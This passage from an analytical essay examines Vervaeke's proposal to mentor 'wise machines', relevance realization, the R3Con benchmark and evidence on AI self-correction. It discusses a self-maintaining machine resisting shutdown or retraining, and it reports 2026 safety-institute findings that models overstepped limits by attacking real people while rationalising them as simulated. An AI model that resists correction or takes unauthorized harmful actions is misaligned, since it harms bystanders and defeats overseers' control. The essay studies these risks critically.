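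Vervaeke says more about the aims of mentoring than about its methods. Mentoring would begin with machines that can already care and correct themselves. People would bring them into a culture, show them by example what good thinking looks like, and put more wisdom into the text they learn from. He has his own teaching in mind. Former students write to him ten or fifteen years later to say they have forgotten most of the facts he taught them, but that he taught them how to think and care.

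Vervaeke wants the machines to care as much as they can about what is true, good and beautiful, rather than take their standards from human wishes. However powerful they became, they would find themselves insignificant beside the complexity of reality, and he hopes this would make them humble. He calls them "Silicon Sages" to discourage people from treating them as gods. Pageau thinks people have already started putting AI above themselves. His daughter received a survey from the Quebec government asking whether students would confide in AI counsellors, on the grounds that an AI has no human prejudices.

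The same reasoning leads Vervaeke to ask, in New Savanna's notes, "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?" Today's systems act only for their users. He argues that a machine would have its own reason to prefer a true answer to a false one if it could flourish, but has none if nothing can go well or badly for it.

The comparison with children leaves out most of the difficulty. Evolution gives children needs, emotions and a readiness to learn from adults before any mentoring begins. Engineers would have to build the equivalent into a machine. Vervaeke doesn't provide a curriculum for the mentoring that would follow, or a test of whether it has worked.

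### Why people would have to become wiser first

Human intelligence is easy to find and copy. Children develop it if they have decent food, people to talk to and no serious abuse. But people have to cultivate rationality and wisdom, and Vervaeke doubts that many of those building AI have much of either. Anyone who wants wise machines will need wise people to model them on and wiser text to train them on.

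Vervaeke thinks wisdom is scarce. When he asks his students where they go for information, they hold up their phones. When he asks where they go for knowledge, they name science, but more hesitantly. When he asks where they go for wisdom, they fall anxiously silent. He connects this silence with the decline of religion, which used to provide communities and practices for dealing with self-deception. He calls the cultivation of wisdom "not optional". He also expects theology to become important again, because people will have to learn to relate to beings greater than themselves. He still urges his own field to learn from religious studies, most recently in Anagoge Podcast's *Zen Neoplatonism and the Nature of Reality with John Vervaeke* (2026).

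The obstacle gives Vervaeke some hope, since nobody could build a wise machine without taking wisdom seriously. It may be smaller than he thinks. He says that many of his students now surpass him, so a pupil doesn't need a teacher wiser than itself. When Pageau worries that violent patterns such as scapegoating are hidden in the language that models learn from, Vervaeke answers that Plato, the Buddha and Jesus also influenced that language. If he is right, much of the wise text a model would need already exists.

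Schindler worries more about what machines will do to people. Machines may soon write music and design homes, bus routes and menus. People who adapt to a heartless kind of intelligence could become more heartless themselves, which would make wise role models even harder to find.

### Wisdom as a set of strategies

In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues agree that AI has become smarter without becoming wiser, but they hope to start from systems much like today's. The group includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Igor Grossmann.

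They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimization can't solve. For example, the values at stake may have no common scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the choice may change what the chooser wants. In other cases a best answer exists, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computing.

People approach these problems with what the paper calls object-level strategies, which suggest what to do. They include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal methods such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies can conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". People therefore also need metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones by finding missing information, choosing between conflicting suggestions and checking that the result makes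 sense.

In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist named Daphne has the intellectual humility to recognize that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether the case is too unusual for his expertise to apply, and then adopts his view. Johnson and colleagues think AI is weakest at this kind of metacognition, and point out that language models often produce made-up answers instead of "I don't know." They expect wiser AI to be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer.

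Typical training makes these strategies hard to teach because it rewards a model for its outputs, not its reasoning. A model could learn to give a wise person's answers without having chosen them wisely. The paper suggests training a model first to recognize when a strategy such as humility is appropriate, and then to carry it out. Another option is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and reward it only when both are right. If training isn't enough, engineers may have to change the model's design, for instance by adding checkpoints where it pauses to reassess if its confidence is too low.

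Rewarding models for the strategies they state might teach them to profess humility without changing how they reason. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations can misrepresent their actual reasoning.

To test for wisdom, they would start with tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. A model would read a new and detailed social dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human raters would score its reflections against fixed criteria. Other models could do the scoring if their marks agreed. Some dilemmas should concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. No test can substitute for experience in the real world, so they want AI to enter it slowly.

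They are also wary of aligning AI with human values, because people disagree about values and locking today's into machines could stall moral progress. They would rather align AI with good ways of reasoning. For example, an AI could lean towards inaction when an action risks harm by the standards of any of several conflicting norms, and try to learn what those norms are. They would also rely on institutions such as governments and markets, which at their best already channel people's conflicting interests in useful directions.

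### Does a wise machine have to care?

Like Johnson and colleagues, Vervaeke doubts that anyone can write down enough rules, and he does not want machines simply to adopt present human values. He disagrees with them about whether a machine needs to care.

A confidence trickster has most of the metacognitive strategies in Johnson and colleagues' paper, but he isn't wise. He studies his victim's point of view, adapts to the situation, plans for several scenarios and knows what he doesn't know. Johnson and colleagues recognize that metacognition isn't the whole of wisdom, and that most psychologists include concern for others. They suggest that serving the common good may often be the best policy even for a selfish agent, if it deals repeatedly with the same partners or has a reputation to protect. They also cite evidence that people who reason wisely cooperate more. But those people already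 had human feelings, and a trickster who moves to a new town every month has little reputation to lose. The paper leaves open whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends.

Caring about truth fills only part of this gap. The trickster cares about the truth, since he has to know what his victim believes and how much money she has, but he lacks concern for her. Vervaeke wants machines to care about the good as well, but he doesn't show how a machine that looks after itself would come to care about anyone else. He suggests that people's care for the true, the good and the beautiful grew out of simple bodily caring, much as speech uses a tongue that evolved for other purposes. That may have happened in humans, a highly social species, but it is little reason to expect the same of a machine.

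The strategies are also more practical, because engineers can train a model in them now and measure the results, whereas Vervaeke's proposal can't be carried out until someone builds a machine that can care.

### Could people still correct it?

A machine with its own flourishing to look after might be harder to correct. Vervaeke describes autopoietic things as organizing themselves to seek the conditions that produce, protect and promote their own existence. An autopoietic machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were also committed to the good, it might resist retraining because it thought its trainers were mistaken about what is good.

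Vervaeke agreed when Schindler called the prospect of such machines frightening, and said this was why he kept calling it a threshold. But he expects caring and humility to grow along with rationality, so a machine far better than people at solving problems could also be far humbler. He cites the examples of Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha as evidence, since they cared deeply about others and adapted to whomever they were talking to.

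Vervaeke sees three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same. They might fail to become enlightened, in which case people would learn what is special about themselves. Or they might become enlightened and leave, as in the film *Her*, though he thinks this is the least likely.

The joke is a fair objection, because Vervaeke's outcomes leave out a machine that is powerful, protects itself and is sincerely wrong about what is good. The sages are weak evidence against this possibility, because people remember them as sages partly for their compassion, and because they had human bodies and needs. A machine could also be humble before reality, doubting its grasp of the universe, and still trust its own judgment over that of the engineer who can switch it off.

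On Into the Impossible, Vervaeke concedes there are "no guarantees" with children either. But a toddler can't overpower its parents, and an adult who turns out badly still has to deal with neighbours, police and courts. A machine might surpass its mentors before they knew how it had turned out.

His doubts about programming don't resolve the objection, because they apply most strongly once someone has built a machine that can remake itself. Until then, as he himself insists, people can decide not to build one. They could still train AI in the strategies that Johnson and colleagues recommend, since a machine can seek other perspectives or hold back from a harmful action without having a life of its own to protect.

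## Can a computer realize relevance and correct its own errors?

Vervaeke's hope for wise machines depends on whether a machine could realize relevance. A paper he co-wrote with Jaeger and others seems to rule this out for anything that runs on a computer. They argue that living things and algorithms inhabit different kinds of world, and that only living things face the problem of relevance.

### Large worlds and small worlds

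The distinction between small and large worlds goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. A small world, such as chess, has a set of possible states, moves and goals fixed in advance, while a large world does not. A bacterium in a pond lives in a large world, where it gets few clear signals and countless chemical differences around it might matter.

An algorithm works with the symbols, data formats and operations that its programmers gave it. Jaeger and colleagues therefore argue that every algorithm operates in a "small world", one that is predefined, however large it may be. A self-driving car's software handles real traffic, but only through sensors and data formats that engineers supplied.

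Jaeger and colleagues argue that relevance realization can't be an algorithm, because it turns a vague situation into a problem definite enough for an algorithm to solve. In their view, an algorithm for working out which features of the large world are relevant would be doing another search, which needs its own search space. Deciding what belongs in that space would require a further search, and so on without end.

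In their view, organisms manage this because they have goals of their own, and things become relevant by helping or hindering those goals. The goals come from autopoiesis, or self-production. In a cell, metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The membrane, which is made of those same proteins and fats, keeps the chemistry right by controlling what enters and leaves. If any one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. So the cell has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to keep these processes running.

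A goal also needs a motive, which Jaeger and colleagues trace to mortality. A system that can't die or suffer damage has no reason to act. An engineer can erase a program and reload it a year later, and it will run exactly as before.

They also cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm can completely capture a system whose parts produce one another in this circular way. They accept that programs can imitate relevance realization, but think these programs will always miss some "semantic residue". They call purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream".

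### Where the argument is weakest

The regress argument proves less than it seems to, because if finding out what is relevant always took a further search, organisms would be stuck as well. Jaeger and colleagues explain that bacteria aren't stuck because countless generations of trial and error left them with a mechanism that responds to the right chemicals without searching. This is a good answer, but computationalists, who hold that thinking is a kind of computation, can give the same one. Training an AI system also involves enormous numbers of trials and keeps what works. The trained system then responds to some features and ignores others without first searching for a list of relevant ones.

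Jaeger and colleagues would object that engineers chose what the training rewards. That is true, but the objection concerns whose goals the system serves and doesn't show that a computer can't carry out the process.

The claim about small worlds has a similar problem. Fixed rules at the lowest level don't settle what a system can do at higher levels. The molecules in a brain obey fixed physical laws, yet people find new ways of looking at a problem. Jaeger and colleagues say algorithms can't solve problems that their rules don't already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this hard to test, because whenever a model solves a kind of problem nobody foresaw, a defender of the claim can say the training data contained the solution implicitly.

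They also compare their conclusion with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But the theorems concern proofs within a formal system, so they don't settle whether a computer can simulate a cell. An incomplete model may also be good enough in practice. A weather forecast leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere and can still be right about rain. An algorithm that missed some details might pick out what matters as well as people do, since people miss things too.

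Rosen's argument looks less secure because Jaeger (2023), the paper's first author, grants in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that software can reproduce the circular organization of living things, using programs that rewrite their own rules. He thinks this still wouldn't be enough, because a cell's "software" and "hardware" make each other. The molecules that read the genome are themselves products of it. Computer engineers deliberately keep software and hardware separate so that one machine can run many programs.

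Whether a simulation is enough probably depends on which part of relevance realization it simulates. Philosophers often point out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, whereas a simulated calculation gives a real answer. Finding the one important sentence in a file seems like the calculation, because a program that reliably finds the sentence has actually found it. Having something at stake seems more like the storm, because if a simulated cell starves, the engineer can restart it and nothing has been lost. The argument is therefore much stronger for caring than for cognition in general, but the paper's conclusion covers both.

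Even the question of whether a computer can care depends partly on how "agent" is defined. Jaeger and colleagues count only organisms as true agents. *Varieties of agency* (Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp, 2025), the introduction to the collection that includes Jaeger and colleagues' paper, summarizes a different approach by another contributor, Wong. He recommends looking at how a system behaves as well as how it is built, and warns against "chauvinistic assumptions" that rule out AI beforehand.

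Mortality also explains some human goals better than others. It explains why a hungry person notices food, but not why someone spends thirty years on a theorem.

### Could anyone mentor such a machine?

The paper ends with the claim that people know the world through caring about it, and that "no machine will ever understand that." Vervaeke put his name to this fourteen months after releasing the video essay that urged people to raise machines as they raise children.

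The two positions are consistent if he means different things by "machine". In the paper, a machine is a physical device that runs an algorithm. Mentoring would begin with autopoietic machines, which wouldn't be machines in the paper's sense.

Jaeger argues that such a system would have to make its own hardware, to its own specifications. Engineers would need a computing design that lets the system have its own goals, and nobody knows what that would look like. They would also have to stop separating hardware from software, and he regards today's brain-inspired chips as a tiny first step in that direction. They would need far more flexible materials, too. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come out of a biological laboratory.

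A robot that charges its battery and replaces its worn parts wouldn't count as self-manufacturing, because factories make the battery and the parts. But self-manufacture may be a matter of degree, since people can't make their own vitamin C and cows can't digest grass without gut microbes. A colony of robots that mined its own ore and built its own replacements would come much closer to self-manufacture than any present machine. Jaeger says that living matter differs from other matter in its organization, not its ingredients, so he has no obvious reason to exclude machines made of metal.

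Self-maintaining artificial systems could therefore reconcile the paper with the mentoring proposal, but the proposal would then be about something closer to a new form of life than to a better language model. Putting more wisdom into the text that models learn from, as Vervaeke advises, wouldn't give those models anything at stake. Jaeger, by contrast, thinks self-maintaining systems are so unlikely that people should worry instead about what narrow AI does to human behaviour.

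### Software that looks for what matters

Theologitis and colleagues set aside the question of caring and used Vervaeke's theory to guide the design of their software, R3Con. It answers questions about document collections too large for a language model to read at once. One test question was how many people Dracula killed on the voyage to England and during his stay there, and who they were. The novel consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings, and none of their writers knows the whole story.

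R3Con works in three phases. In the first, a language model summarizes each document, keeping only what bears on the question. Then it summarizes each document again, using the earlier summaries of all the others. It isn't given its earlier summary of the same document, because that summary may have missed the point. After the first round, the summary of the ship's log says that the captain expects to die, and the summary of the newspaper report mentions a dead helmsman. After the second, both record the captain's death.

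In the second phase, the model chooses how to organize the evidence. For Dracula, it chose to group the deaths by whether they happened at sea or in England, and to list each victim's name, the cause of death and the supporting evidence. It then goes back to the original documents to fill in the details. For a question about company finances, it might choose a hierarchy or a network instead.

In the third phase, a coding agent (a model that writes and runs short programs) searches this organized evidence and answers the question with the summaries at hand.

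R3Con found all 13 victims. Nine other systems failed to account for the deaths on the ship. One of them updates a running memory as it reads, and the missing sailors were no longer in that memory by the time the system reached the passages that place Dracula on board.

Theologitis and colleagues also ran two larger tests. CorpusQA's questions require combining information from hundreds of documents, and Loong tests several kinds of reasoning over long collections of documents. R3Con and eight of the nine competing systems used the same language model.

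| System | Correct on CorpusQA | Correct on Loong |
|---|---|---|
| R3Con | 70.64% | 37.43% |
| Best of the nine rivals | 50.76% | 29.01% |
| R3Con without the relevance phase | 52.58% | 23.96% |
| R3Con without the structuring phase | 63.22% | 32.97% |

Removing the relevance phase reduced performance the most. On Loong, R3Con led by about 9 points on questions that required a chain of evidence, but by only 2.5 points on questions that required finding a single fact. The theory would predict this, since a chain contains facts that matter only in light of others. On Loong's legal cases, however, R3Con had almost no lead, scoring 24.29% against the best rival's 24.26%.

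Rereading may also matter less than the Dracula example suggests. Theologitis and colleagues report that R3Con loses little accuracy with fewer rounds of summarizing. With only one round, the model summarizes each document without any information about the others, although the later phases still use all the summaries. Much of the gain on these tests may therefore come from having the question available while reading.

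A stronger model can also do about as well without the theory. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 70% on CorpusQA using Sonnet 5, with the documents simply placed in a folder. This cost $1,625, 3.7 times R3Con's $439.

These results count against the claim that algorithms can't frame problems. R3Con starts with a loosely worded question, then selects the relevant evidence and a way to organize it. Engineers can evidently build software that finds what is relevant to a given task, but a person still has to supply the task. R3Con would never raise the question of how many people Dracula killed, because it has no reason of its own to care about the answer.

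ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games and also withholds the instructions, so a model has to discover each game's aim by playing. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. It also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model beat the human benchmark for efficient play on 96% of levels. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms can handle only familiar problems. But a designer had still given each game an aim for the model to find.

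### Does intelligence outrun self-correction?

A system can be good at judging what matters but bad at noticing when it has misjudged. Vervaeke claims that as machines become more powerful, they will also become more capable of deceiving themselves unless they learn to correct themselves. His claim is about machines in general, and this report, not Vervaeke, applies it to the following results.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, whereas real work requires a model to gather context and handle more complexity. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On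 research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which closely resembles myside bias.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the real work Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. Similarly, Stanovich found that people's intelligence only partly predicts how well they reason. The leading models had averaged 65% in October, so if the grading was comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, which doesn't suggest that the problem is getting steadily worse. These scores measure the quality of the finished work, which depends only partly on self-correction, and they reflect one organization's standards.

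More worrying evidence comes from a security incident in July 2026, when models undergoing cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorized actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulations with Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious case. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

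A person who acted like this would seem to be deceiving himself. He knows his actions are harmful, but he finds a convenient reason to believe they aren't. This fits Vervaeke's view that knowing the facts isn't enough for someone who doesn't care about them.

A more mundane possibility is that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks and, separately, for answering ethical questions well, without connecting the two. The harm to the people it attacked would be the same either way, but only self-deception would support Vervaeke's theory, and the experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

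Newer models don't consistently do worse at staying within their limits, as we would expect if self-correction simply fell behind as intelligence grew. GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits in simulations more often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). But AISI found that Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked less often. These newer Claude models also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their lower attack rate harder to interpret.

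### Is mathematics a small world?

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can correct itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the fourth level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. A single bad step can ruin a proof, so a model that never caught its own mistakes would be unlikely to achieve these results.

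Jaeger counts intricate proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms outperform people. This fairly describes checking a proof, where every step must follow fixed rules. Finding a proof is different, because the rules allow endless valid steps and nearly all of them don't help prove the theorem.

Vervaeke's own work makes it difficult to dismiss mathematics as a small world. Jaeger and colleagues say that a small world has only one possible frame. But the chessboard with two missing corners is a completely well-defined problem, and Vervaeke and Ferraro use it to show how a solver has to change frames. If a person who notices the colours is realizing relevance, then a model that finds the key idea of a proof probably is too.

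Mathematics also differs from Epoch's tasks in that a proof checker can reject a wrong argument and the model can then try again. No such checker exists for a research plan, or for a model's belief that the people it is dealing with are simulated. Current systems may correct themselves well when they get clear external feedback but poorly when they have to judge their own work. This claim is narrower than Vervaeke's and easier to test. Researchers could give the same models matched tasks with and without a checker and count how often the models revise a wrong first answer.
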